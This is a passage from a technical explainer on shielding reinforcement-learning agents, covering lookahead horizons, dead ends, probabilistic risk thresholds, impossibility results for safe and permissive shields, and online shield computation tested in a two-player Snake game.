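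Fuel is a worse case. Suppose a robot leaves its charger with 100 units of charge, uses one unit per step even when it stands still, and must not run out before it gets back. When it is 50 squares away with 50 units left, it can just return. If it goes one square further, it has 49 units left and needs 51, but the battery won't be empty for another 49 steps. The shield needs a horizon of 50 to block that extra step, and a battery twice as large would need a horizon of 100. Trying action sequences one at a time is infeasible at that length. A search that merges sequences ending on the same square with the same charge might still look that far ahead, because 50 moves on an open grid reach only 5,101 squares.

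A slow leak can delay the violation much longer. If a robot cracks a pipe that nobody can repair, and a 1,000-litre tank loses a tenth of a litre per minute, the tank runs dry in about a week, which is 10,000 one-minute steps after the mistake. The Atari bowling throw has a shorter delay, and the shallow Atari properties have short delays by definition.

Thomas and colleagues don't use the assumption to build a shield. They use it to calculate how large a penalty has to be for an optimal policy to avoid dead ends. After a violation, the agent receives −*C* at every step forever. If ordinary rewards lie between *r*_min and *r*_max, and rewards one step later count for a fraction *γ* as much, a safe action is always worth more than an unsafe one when

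*C* > (*r*_max − *r*_min) / *γ*^*H*\* − *r*_max.

The right-hand side compares the lowest return the agent can get by staying safe with the highest it can get before and after a violation *H*\* steps away. (If the agent's action only takes it into the dead end, the violation can come one step later, which barely changes the numbers.) With rewards between 0 and 1 and *γ* = 0.99, the penalty must exceed about 0.11 for a delay of ten steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and 23,000 for 1,000 steps. Distant harm is therefore a problem for discounted rewards as well as for lookahead, but with discounted rewards a designer who knows the delay can compensate by raising the penalty.

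Thomas and colleagues did not know *H*\* in their experiments. They trained four simulated robots to move forward without falling over or, in one case, touching the ground with its head. They tried horizons of 5 and 10 and used 10 throughout because it worked slightly better. Their method achieved competitive rewards with fewer violations than the alternatives they tested. This suggests that short predictions are useful for such tasks, but doesn't establish that every dead end was shorter than ten steps.

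### Dead ends without a time limit

Another line of work defines dead ends without reference to a horizon. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) study agents that keep acting in a dead end for some time before they reach a bad final state. They focus on what they call the bridge effect, where there are many dead ends and the rewards are far from the start, as on a long bridge without railings. An agent that explores at random will nearly always fall off before it reaches the other side, so ordinary exploration can take too many training steps to be practical.

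Their remedy is a "security condition" that limits how often the agent may try a dangerous action. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general version. If an action leads to a dead end or an immediate bad outcome with probability at least *λ*, the agent may choose it with probability at most 1 − *λ*. When an action is 80% likely to lead to a dead end, for example, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time. This condition is weaker than a shield, which would block the action.

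Fatemi and colleagues find the dead ends by giving the agent a reward of −1 for reaching a bad final state and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the highest expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. Then −*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after that action, and *s* is a dead end exactly when *Q*(*s*, *a*) = −1 for every action. A policy that chooses each action with probability at most 1 + *Q*(*s*, *a*) satisfies the security condition.

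Without discounting, the delay doesn't affect the value, so every cell of the conveyor belt has the value −1 however long the belt is. In Life-Gate, a small test problem, an agent that enters a dead end drifts for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate". Fatemi and colleagues could still identify most of the dead ends from learned values, using a cut-off of −0.7 because training was not quite complete.

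This definition of a dead end is also narrower than being outside the winning region *W*. A state is a dead end only if a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does, but it falls outside *W* if the environment could force a violation, however unlikely that is. When outcomes are random, many states are therefore outside *W* without being dead ends.

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They estimate that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died reduced their chances of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. The method identifies dead ends using value functions estimated from past treatment. Nobody can test whether a different treatment would have saved a patient classified as being in a dead end, whereas anyone can verify that there is no way off the conveyor belt.

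### Three ways for a shield to fail

A shielded agent may come to harm because there is a dead end beyond the horizon, because the model is wrong, or because the safety specification leaves out the harm. The conveyor belt can illustrate all three.

With a correct model and a horizon of 5, the robot steps onto the belt because the acid is six steps away. The dead end lies beyond the horizon, and one more step of lookahead would prevent the accident.

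Now suppose the model includes an exit at cell 3, but the real exit is locked. In the model, the robot can step on, ride to cell 3 and get off, so every shield based on this model, including the classical one, lets it step on. If the model had included both possible results of trying the exit (reaching the floor or staying on the belt), the shield would have guarded against the worse one by keeping the robot off the belt.

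*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this point for classical shields. If a shield only has to keep the agent out of bad states, its guarantee carries over to the real system as long as the model includes every transition that can really occur. The model's probabilities can be wrong, and it can include transitions that never occur. If it leaves out real transitions, the same guarantee is generally impossible. If the shield must also ensure that the agent can still reach a goal, the model has to contain exactly the real transitions, because an extra one might make the goal look reachable when it isn't.

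A designer may lengthen the horizon to catch distant dead ends, but doing so can make model errors worse. Thomas and colleagues explain that a learned model uses its own imperfect predictions as inputs for the next ones, so its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

Finally, suppose the belt ends in boiling water and the specification lists only acid as unsafe. The water counts as a safe state, so it belongs to *V*(0). The robot can stay in it forever, so the water also belongs to *W*. A shield with a perfect model and an infinite horizon would still let the robot ride into the water. An Atari labelling program that misses an overheated gun causes the same kind of failure.

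These failures can look alike after an accident, because in each case the shield approved an action and harm followed. An investigator can tell them apart by replaying the agent's actions in the model. If the replay never reaches the harmful state, the model is wrong. If it reaches the state but the state is labeled safe, the specification is incomplete. If it reaches the state and the state is labeled unsafe, the model and specification covered the harm, but the shield's lookahead was too short.

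## What does a lookahead shield promise when outcomes are random?

The sets *V*(*k*) don't account for how likely each outcome is. If every action has some small chance of causing a violation, even *V*(1) is empty and no action passes the check. A shield for such a system has to use probabilities, and it can guarantee only that a violation is unlikely. How useful that guarantee is depends on whether the probability covers the next few steps or a whole episode.

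### Why absolute safety is often out of reach

In their review, Könighofer and colleagues suggest modelling parts such as sensors and actuators as failing with some probability. These parts seldom fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do, so a model without failures is too optimistic, and one in which an opponent can cause a failure at any moment is too pessimistic to be useful.

Even tiny probabilities add up over many steps. Suppose a drone's motor fails with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, whatever the drone does. Over 100,000 steps, the probability of a failure is above 99.99%, and over unlimited time it is 1. Jansen and colleagues note that the long-run probability of a violation is often 1. A shield with an infinite horizon would then assign the same risk to hovering and flying into a wall, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

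When outcomes are random, a shield often needs a finite horizon to compare actions at all, which is one reason Jansen and colleagues look only ten steps ahead. In a deterministic game, a short horizon only saves computation.

### The lowest risk within *k* steps

Let *r*(*s*, *k*) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within *k* steps from *s*, if the agent acts as safely as it can. A backward recursion gives its value:

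- *r*(*s*, *k*) = 1 if *s* is unsafe.
- *r*(*s*, 0) = 0 if *s* is safe.
- Otherwise, *r*(*s*, *k*) = min over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *r*(*s*′, *k* − 1).

The sum runs over all possible next states *s*′ and weights the risk in each by its probability. With a horizon of *H*, the risk of a proposed action is

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *r*(*s*′, *H* − 1).

The computation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the number of steps. A shield can also run it during play for only the states within reach. The recursion extends the nested sets, since *r*(*s*, *k*) = 0 exactly when *s* is in *V*(*k*).

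In the drone's grid, suppose the wind blows the drone off course 5% of the time, 5A and 5B both hold buildings, and the drone can only go north or east. Suppose also that it is safe once it reaches 3B or 4B. From 4A, going east always ends in a building, and going north does so 5% of the time, so *r*(4A, 1) = 0.05. From 3A, going north has no risk. Going east takes the drone to 4A 95% of the time, and the wind carries it to 4B the other 5%. With a horizon of 2, the risk of going east is therefore 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%.

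### Relative and absolute thresholds

The simplest rule is an absolute threshold, which allows every action whose risk is at most *λ*. Könighofer and colleagues use this rule in their review. In one demonstration, a drone had to deliver a package in a windy grid, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead with thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5%. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. The agents with 3% and 5% thresholds learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded agent or the 0% agent, which took a long detour around the buildings.

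An absolute threshold can block every action. With *λ* = 3%, a drone at 4A has no permitted move, because even the safer move has a 5% risk. The designer has to add a fallback for such cases, such as landing or taking the least risky action.

A relative threshold avoids this problem. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, the published version of the Pac-Man study, compare each action with the safest one available in the same state. For a number *δ* between 0 and 1, their shield is

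allowed(*s*) = { *a* : *δ* · risk(*s*, *a*) ≤ lowest risk of any action in *s* }.

With *δ* = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with *δ* = 0 it allows everything. With *δ* = 0.5, it allows any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. (The paper's introduction describes *δ* as a limit on how much an action may increase the risk, which sounds like a difference, but the formula uses a ratio.)

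This rule never blocks every action. The safest action always passes, because multiplying its risk by a number no greater than 1 can't increase it. Könighofer and colleagues chose a relative threshold for their online shields partly for this reason. However, an allowed action may still be very risky. If the lowest risk in a state is 40%, a shield with *δ* = 0.5 allows actions with a risk of up to 80%.

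At the other extreme, the formula is very strict when some action has zero risk. The right-hand side is then zero, so any positive *δ* blocks every action that carries any risk. At 3A, where going north is free of risk, the shield forbids going east, which has a risk of 4.75%. One square further on, at 4A, the same shield allows the drone to go north at a risk of 5%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, where they tested the rule on four problems that an agent could solve without any risk. In all four, the shield allowed no risky action, just like a classical shield. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering *δ* for a while when the agent stops making progress, but if a zero-risk action exists, the shield still blocks every risky action until *δ* reaches exactly zero, and then it blocks nothing. An additive rule, which allows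 any action whose risk exceeds the lowest by at most *δ*, doesn't have this flaw.

In Pac-Man, the relative threshold helped most in small mazes. Over 300 training games in a maze with one ghost, the shielded agent won 84% and the unshielded agent 4%. With two ghosts, the figures were 40% and 4%, and with three ghosts, 7% and 1%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither agent won a game, but the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the agent from being surrounded.

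Treating each ghost separately may have contributed, because Jansen and colleagues combine the risks as if they were independent. In a corridor with a ghost at each end, the agent can escape either ghost by running towards the other, so each risk can be low even though the agent is trapped.

### From one window to a whole episode

A limit on the risk in each window says little about an episode that contains many windows. The motor that fails once in 10,000 steps has a risk of about 1% in any window of 100 steps, so it passes an absolute threshold of 1% every time. In an episode of 10,000 steps there are 100 such windows, and the probability of at least one failure is

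1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The agent did nothing reckless, and every check was correct. If the windows aren't independent, but the risk in each is at most 1% whatever happened before, 63% is still an upper limit for the episode, though not a useful one. To keep the risk of the whole episode at 1%, each window could contribute only about 0.01%.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest choosing the horizon to match the length of the mission or the battery life. A single window then covers the whole episode, so there are no risks from separate windows to add up. The longer horizon takes more computation, and it leaves a separate problem unsolved.

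### Assuming that the agent will be careful later

The recursion takes the minimum over actions at every later step, so it gives the risk of an action assuming the agent then acts as safely as possible, which the agent is not required to do.

In the review's example of this effect, an agent makes four decisions in a row. Each time it can take a cautious action with no risk or a bold action with a 10% risk. The total risk over the four steps must not exceed 10%, so the agent may be bold only once. Before the first step, the shield calculates that a bold action followed by three cautious ones has a risk of exactly 10%, and allows it. If the agent survives, the shield allows a bold action at the next step for the same reason. An agent that is bold all four times passes every check, but its total risk is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. The horizon covers the entire episode, so the excess risk comes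 from the optimistic assumption that later actions will be cautious, not from the number of windows.

The shield could instead assume the worst about later steps. Jansen and colleagues warn that this can leave the agent with no permitted action, as happens in the four-step example. Even if the agent is cautious at first, three bold actions could follow, with a total risk of 27%, so the shield would block both actions at the start.

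A shield can also keep a record of the risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues decided against this because such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they block actions because of risks the agent has already survived. The last objection is reasonable if the aim is only to prevent reckless actions, since a second risky action is no more dangerous than the first. But a limit on risk over the whole episode also covers the runs in which the first risky action ended badly, so enforcing it requires counting risks even when the agent survives them.

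A designer can also divide the permitted risk among the steps in advance. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli give each step its own threshold, and the thresholds add up to no more than the limit for the episode. With a limit of *ε* and *T* steps, each step can get *ε*/*T*. For an endless task, the thresholds can shrink so that their infinite sum stays below *ε*. The shield allows an action only if taking it and then following the backup policy forever has a risk below the current threshold, and otherwise the backup policy acts. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this respects the overall limit if the backup policy does so from the start and the shield knows the risks correctly. (Estimating them from data weakens the guarantee.)

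Equal shares can be too restrictive. In the four-step example, each step would get 2.5%, so the agent could never take a bold action, even though one would be acceptable.

### Local thresholds fail without a horizon too

Heck and colleagues study a specification with no fixed horizon, which requires the probability of ever reaching a bad state to be at most *ν*. Their risks account for the whole future, so a short lookahead can't be the cause of what goes wrong.

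Their counterexample is equivalent to a flight with three legs. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of crashing or a detour with none. The last leg has an unavoidable risk of 10%. With two detours, the total risk is 10%. With one shortcut it is 19%, and with two it is 27.1%. If the limit is 20%, the drone may take either shortcut but not both. (The paper's introduction uses a limit of 10%, at which even one shortcut is too many, but its worked example uses 20%.)

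A shield that bases its decisions only on the current state can't enforce this limit without leaving some of the permitted risk unused. On each leg, the shortcut has a risk of 19% if the drone is careful afterwards, and the detour has a risk of 10%. An absolute threshold of 20% allows both shortcuts, as does a relative threshold with *δ* up to about 0.53, while a higher *δ* blocks both. No setting of either threshold allows exactly one shortcut, because the decision on the second leg would have to depend on what the drone did on the first.

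### No shield is both safe and maximally permissive

Keeping a record of the past solves the three-leg flight problem, but not the general one. The classical shield makes every agent safe and never interferes with one that is already safe. Jansen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that probabilistic guarantees had no counterpart to this maximally permissive solution. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can have both properties for every model when the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1.

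The proof uses a model with five states. A coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a safe action and a disastrous action that always leads to disaster, and the probability of disaster may not exceed 50%. An agent that takes the disastrous action in only one of the rooms, whichever it is, stays within this limit. An agent that takes it in both has a 100% risk of disaster, so a safe shield must block the action in at least one room.

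- Suppose the shield blocks the disastrous action in room 1. Then it also interferes with the agent that is reckless only in room 1, which was within the limit.
- Suppose the shield allows that action in room 1. Then it has to block the disastrous action in room 2, and it interferes with the agent that is reckless only there.

In room 1, the shield receives the same history and proposed action regardless of what the agent would have done in room 2. Whether the agent meets the limit depends on what it does in both rooms, but each run includes only one of them. The same argument applies to any limit between 0 and 1 if the random first step is chosen suitably.

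Fixing the length of the episode or giving the shield perfect lookahead wouldn't change the result, because the game ends after two steps. The proof depends on the shield observing only the choices the agent makes along the way. If the shield could inspect the agent's entire policy, it could work out what the agent would do in the other room, but it would have to analyse the policy over the whole model.

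### Optimistic and pessimistic tallies

No shield can have both properties, so Heck and colleagues construct shields that each have one property in full and a weaker version of the other.

Their optimistic shield starts with a budget equal to the limit minus the lowest achievable risk. At each step, it charges the agent for the extra risk of its choice:

charge = (probability of having reached this point) × (risk of the choice − lowest risk in this state).

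The probability in the first factor covers both the agent's random choices and chance events along the path. The shield allows a choice if the total charge stays within the budget, and otherwise allows only the safest actions.

On the three-leg flight, the budget is 20% − 10% = 10%. Taking the first shortcut uses 19% − 10% = 9%, so the shield allows it. The drone then reaches the second leg with probability 90%, so a second shortcut would use another 0.9 × 9% = 8.1%. That would bring the total to 17.1%, so the shield blocks the second shortcut. If the drone takes the detour first, the second shortcut uses 9% and the shield allows it. No local threshold could make the decision on the second shortcut depend on the first choice in this way.

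In the two-room game, however, the optimistic shield fails. The risk budget is 50%, and choosing disaster in either room adds 0.5 × 100% = 50% to the risk. The shield allows disaster in room 1 by assuming the agent would have been careful in room 2, and vice versa. An agent that chooses disaster in both rooms therefore has a 100% risk. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it guarantees only that the choices seen so far are consistent with some safe policy.

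The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the worst possible choices on every path it didn't take. When the agent chooses more safely than that, it builds up a margin, and the shield allows risky choices only once the margin is large enough. On the three-leg flight, the drone has to take the first detour before it may take the second shortcut. In the two-room game, the shield blocks disaster in both rooms, so the permitted 50% risk goes unused. The pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit, but it may interfere with any agent whose choices so far are consistent with an unsafe policy.

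Between these two are safe shields that can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe, which Heck and colleagues call saturated. In the two-room game, one saturated shield allows disaster only in room 1 and another only in room 2. Others split the allowance, for example by letting the agent choose disaster up to 30% of the time in room 1 and up to 70% in room 2. All of them are safe and use the full 50%, so the best choice depends on where the agent has most to gain from taking risks.

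### Building a shield between episodes

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. They approach it gradually, starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions. They then go through a list of choices the agent has proposed, each with the history that led to it. They allow each choice in turn and calculate the risk of the worst agent that the enlarged shield would permit. They keep the choice if that risk is within the limit and remove it otherwise.

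An offline shield takes the list from old logs, and an online shield takes it from the agent's current activity. "Online" here means that the shield is updated after each episode, not that it looks ahead during play. Because the shield stays fixed during an episode, it blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it from the next episode on. The order of proposals matters because early choices use up allowed risk that might have been more useful for later ones.

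Updating the shield in the middle of an episode would be unsafe. If the agent lands in room 1, the updated shield could allow the disastrous action there and still be safe on its own. The same is true of room 2. But if the shield is updated this way in both cases, the agent meets disaster whichever room it lands in.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device that has to serve requests, and two drone deliveries. The results below are for an agent trained only to maximize reward, with a limit of 20%. They list the probability of reaching a bad state under each shield and the share of actions the shield allowed.

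| Task | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Additive threshold | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%; 2.0% | 12.5%; 73.5% | 12.5%; 93.6% | 12.5%; 96.8% |
| Battery-powered device | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; 100% | 6.2%; 87.0% | 9.7%; 90.8% |
| Smaller drone grid | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 53.8% | 20.0%; 65.6% |
| Larger drone grid | 91.2% | 0%; 16.0% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 19.7%; 73.3% | 20.0%; 74.3% |

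The classical shield leaves the permitted risk unused. In the corridor it blocks 98% of the agent's actions, although the unshielded agent is already within the limit. The additive threshold blocks nothing in two of the tasks, and the agent exceeds the limit in both. In the larger drone grid, the additive threshold allows more actions than the new shields do and keeps the agent within the limit, but it meets the limit only by luck. When an agent acted at random on the same grid under a limit of 5%, the risk with this threshold was 10.1%.

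The shields that used simple tallies did worse. The pessimistic shield behaved almost exactly like the classical one. The optimistic shield let the risk in the larger drone grid reach 58.6%, nearly three times the limit.

For an agent acting at random in the smaller drone grid, the online shield did no better than the classical shield, and both allowed 72.2% of actions at the 20% limit. The online shield probably learned so little because a random agent rarely repeats a long history. A version that uses only the current state allowed 81.2% of this agent's actions, with a risk of 2.7%. But for the reward-seeking agent in the same grid, ignoring history cut the share of allowed actions to 23.9%.

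The computation was fast enough for these tasks. On one processor core, the online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second, including simulation time, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. Longer episodes slow it down. In the smaller drone grid, the rate fell from about 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to about 300 with 200-step episodes. The new shields needed less than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

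These models were small, with between 15 and about 87,000 states. Heck and colleagues assume that the whole model is known and calculate the lowest risk for every state in advance, which took less than a second. In a model too large for that, a lookahead shield can use only the *k*-step risks. A tally based on those would add nothing for an action that leads to a dead end beyond the horizon.

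## How can a shield be computed while the agent is running?

A shield that is computed while the agent is running has to be ready before the agent acts. This is hard if the agent chooses an action many times a second, but many agents have longer. A service robot that has just entered a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues use that time to compute which corridors will be safe to enter next. Their 2022 extension of the paper adds a study of what agents learn with such a shield.

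In their terms, a task is a series of moves the agent carries out without further choices, and a decision state is one in which it chooses its next task. The shield starts analysing the next decision as soon as the agent leaves the current decision state.

### From one junction to the next

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the method with a small map whose corridors form the figure 8 of a digital clock. The four corners and the two ends of the middle bar are junctions. A horizontal corridor takes four moves and a vertical one takes two. The agent starts at the top right and another robot starts at the bottom left. They take turns moving one square, with the agent going first, and must never be on the same square.

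The shield needs a model of the other robot that gives the probability of each task it might choose at each junction. A designer can write this model from knowledge of the system or estimate it from observations. Because the probabilities depend only on the junction, the modelled robot doesn't react to the agent. In the example, suppose the robot chooses each available corridor with equal probability, including the one it has just left.

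Now the agent sets off down the right-hand side towards the middle right junction, two moves away. The shield does the following:

1. Work out where the other robot could be when the agent arrives. After two rounds it is either at the middle left junction or halfway along the bottom corridor, with a probability of 50% each.
2. From each of these situations, add everything that could happen in the next *h* rounds, including the agent's own later choices. Here *h* is 4, the length of the longest corridor.
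3. For each task the agent could choose at the junction, compute the lowest achievable probability of a collision, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.
4. Compare these risks with the threshold, and block the tasks that fail when the agent arrives.

The first two steps produce a small MDP that covers only the near future. Each state records where both robots are, which moves remain in their current tasks and whose turn it is. The horizon *h* starts at the next junction, so in this example the model covers six rounds in total.

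| Agent's next task | Risk if the other robot is at the middle left junction | Risk if it is in the bottom corridor | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, through the middle corridor | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Back up | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Down | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The 67% comes from two kinds of collision. From the middle left junction, the other robot enters the middle corridor with probability 1/3 and meets the agent head-on. If it goes up or down instead, it turns back with probability 1/2 and reaches the junction in the same round as the agent. The total is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Going down leads to a collision in the other case because both robots would reach the bottom right corner after two moves.

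Going back up has no risk, because the agent can see where the other robot has gone before it chooses another corridor. A relative threshold compares each task with the safest one, so for now the shield allows the agent only to go back up.

### Why the model has no loops

The map is full of loops, so both robots could drive around for a while and return to the same squares, with the same tasks and the same robot due to move next. In an ordinary MDP this would be the same state, so its risk would depend partly on itself. Solvers usually handle such circular dependencies by updating all the values repeatedly until they settle.

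The small model avoids this by adding a counter *d* to every state, which counts the rounds since the agent began its current task. The counter goes up by one after the last robot in each round moves, and it never goes down. Within a round, every move passes the turn to the next robot. Choosing a task fills an empty list of moves, and only moving can empty it again. No series of steps can therefore lead back to an earlier state, so the model is a directed acyclic graph.

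The solver can then work backwards from the last round, where a state's risk is 1 if the robots have collided and 0 otherwise. It needs to compute each state's risk only once, after those of the states that follow it. This is the same recursion as for the *k*-step risk, except that *d* counts the rounds already played and *k* counts the rounds remaining.

The counter makes the model somewhat larger, since the same situation can appear once for every value of *d*, or at most seven times in the example. But different histories can still lead to the same state. If the other robot leaves the middle left junction and returns four rounds later, the state is the same whether it went up or down in between, so the shield analyses what follows only once. A search that tries action sequences one by one, like the one for Atari, would repeat that work.

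### Updating the risks on the way

While the agent is still driving, the other robot makes its choice. If the other robot enters the bottom corridor, that rules out one of the two possible arrivals, so only the second column of risks in the table still applies. The middle corridor is then free of risk for the agent, and going down means certain collision. If the other robot goes up the left-hand side instead, going down becomes safe for the agent and the middle corridor has a risk of 67%.

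The update needs little computation because the new situation is already a state in the small model, and the probabilities of what can happen from there haven't changed. The solver can reuse the values it has computed and start from the new state. A task whose risk was zero stays at zero, because no sequence of choices by the other robot could have led to a collision after that task.

Updates can also be necessary for safety. The formal definition gives each task one risk, averaged over the situations in which the agent may arrive. Suppose the other robot enters the bottom corridor only 1% of the time. Going down then has an average risk of 1% and passes an absolute threshold of 1%, although it leads to certain collision whenever the other robot does enter that corridor. An updated shield would block it in time. (The abstract of the 2022 paper describes a finer rule that analyses each possible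 arrival separately, which would also solve the problem.)

### When the answer is late

Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on how long the computation takes, so the agent may reach the junction before the shield is ready. They restrict the method to settings where the agent has an alternative, such as waiting. They also recommend that the average time between decisions be longer than the average computation time. Some computations can still finish late, so the agent needs the alternative even then.

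Waiting must also be safe, and it may not be when others are moving. If the agent in the example waited at the middle right junction for four rounds, the other robot could reach it through the middle corridor, with probability 1/2 × 1/3, or through the bottom right corner, with probability 1/2 × 1/2. The total risk is about 42%, compared with 33% for entering the middle corridor without any check. Waiting works well for a warehouse robot if the other vehicles stop for obstacles, but it is poorly suited to an aircraft. To reduce the harm from late answers, a designer could solve the model for a short horizon first and lengthen it while time remains.

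The method suits agents that make few decisions. If every state is a decision state, as when an agent chooses a joystick position at each step, there is almost no time to compute the shield between decisions. The model also grows much faster, because the agent's options branch at every step. Könighofer and colleagues expect that online shielding would probably not work for such agents.

### How far ahead the shield could look in Snake

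To test the method, Könighofer and colleagues wrote a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a map of corridors and chooses a direction at every crossing. A snake wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its colour, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. The shield has to keep its snake from hitting the other snake or its own body.

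The timing experiment covered 200 shield computations on a laptop processor, with snakes of length 10 and 15 and horizons from 10 to 29. The times include building the model and solving it.

| Horizon *h* | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 20 | Under 1 second | About 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 | Over 10 seconds | Minutes |

Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon. Increasing the horizon from 17 to 20 steps roughly tripled the longest time, a factor of about 1.4 per step. At that rate, a processor twice as fast would allow only about two more steps of lookahead. Könighofer and colleagues argue that horizons close to 30 could still be practical in a factory, where a robot may spend minutes on one task.

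The longest time among 200 computations is also not a guaranteed maximum. Even if none of the 200 takes longer than a second, up to about 1.5% of all computations could (at the 95% confidence level). This matters in Snake because the snake in the classic game never stops moving, so it can't wait for a late result.

The length of the snakes made little difference to the time, although the number of ways a snake can lie on the map grows exponentially with its length. Könighofer and colleagues take this as support for their claim that the method scales to large maps. The reasoning is plausible, since the shield considers only what the snakes can reach within the horizon. But they measured all the times on a single map, so they didn't test the effect of map size directly. They also used only one opponent, and each additional snake multiplies their upper bound on the number of states.

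### One second against six hours

Könighofer and colleagues compare these times with the ten-step offline shield for Pac-Man, which took about six hours to compute. Those six hours covered every decision the agent might face in the maze, so they are not directly comparable with the one second needed for a single decision. In the largest maze, Jansen and colleagues ran 269,426 separate analyses, averaging 0.07 seconds each.

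The tasks differ as well. Analysing Pac-Man's four ghosts separately is much easier than analysing four opponents together. Snake had one opponent, but its shield had to track two long bodies and looked further ahead. The experiments also ran on different processors.

An online shield saves work when the agent meets only a small share of the possible decision states. During training, however, an agent may meet the same states repeatedly. The later Snake agents trained for 270,000 steps. If each step had required a new computation lasting a tenth of a second, the shield would have needed 7.5 hours, more than the offline shield for Pac-Man. Storing results for reuse would reduce this time. At long horizons, the online shield has the advantage again, because an offline shield that needs 10 seconds for each of, say, 20,000 decision states would take more than two days to compute.

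Both approaches remain in use. The tool that Pranger and Könighofer released in 2026 computes and stores all its risk values before training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) recommends online construction for agents with unreliable sensors. The perception system of such an agent outputs a set of states the agent might be in, and a shield computed in advance would need an entry for every possible set. Thirty states allow over a billion sets, but only a few will occur in operation.

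An online shield can also adapt to changes in the environment. If someone closes a corridor, the next small model can leave it out, whereas an offline shield would need recomputing.

### Playing with the shield on

In the first learning experiment, the shield had a horizon of 15 and allowed only the safest corridors at each crossing. The shielded agent never lost a training game because of a collision. Könighofer and colleagues then had each trained agent play 100 games, leaving the shield on for the agent that had trained with it. The shielded agent won 96 games and the unshielded agent 54.

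This is a large difference, but the unshielded agent's learning algorithm used only the distance to the next apple, so the agent could not learn to avoid the other snake. The result shows that a shield can make up for such missing information, but it is weak evidence of how much a shield would help an agent that can perceive the danger.

The later experiments used deep Q-learning, whose neural network received the map and the positions of the apples and both snakes. One agent earned most of its reward by eating apples and tended to keep its distance from the other snake. Another earned more by winning, including by cutting off its opponent, so it had a reason to take risks. In both cases, all the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one.

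### Taking the shield away

An agent trained behind a shield may still prefer unsafe actions, because it hasn't experienced the crashes they lead to. To find out what the agents had learned, Könighofer and colleagues also tested them without the shield.

An informed shield is meant to teach the agent about danger. Whenever the agent enters a state where the shield blocks some actions, the learning algorithm receives a reward of −100 for each blocked action, the same as for losing a game. The agent thus gets information about dangerous actions without taking them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, uses the term "adaption penalty" for a simpler penalty that applies only when the agent selects an unsafe action. An informed shield also penalises blocked actions that the agent never selected.

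The table shows how many of 1,000 games the risk-taking agent won after each kind of training. The percentages are the highest risk the shield allowed. In the last column, every agent played with a shield that allowed a risk of up to 1%.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 919 |
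| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent trained with an ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one. The stricter informed shield recovered 78 of those wins, or about 45%, and the more lenient one recovered 43. The table contains only one trained policy for each method, so the difference between the two informed shields could be due to chance. For the more cautious agent, however, only the stricter informed shield reduced collisions considerably.

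With the shield on, the four agents performed almost equally well, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. None of them lost a game through a collision; they lost only when the other snake finished its apples first. If the agent trains in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, these results favour training without a shield and adding one afterwards. The agent then plays about as well as the others and depends less on the shield if the shield fails. This may not be acceptable for an agent that has to learn on real machines, where crashes during training matter.

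### Why the penalties were not enough

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from the timing of penalties. An unshielded agent is penalised when it crashes, whereas an informed shield penalises actions that could lead to a crash several moves later. The connection between such an action and the crash may be harder to learn.

The size of the penalty may also contribute. With a threshold of 1%, an action with a 2% risk of a crash receives the same −100 as one that makes a crash certain, although the first action's expected crash penalty is only about −2. The agent learns that both are bad but not that one is far worse. A higher threshold avoids penalising small risks but also leaves many dangerous actions unpenalised.

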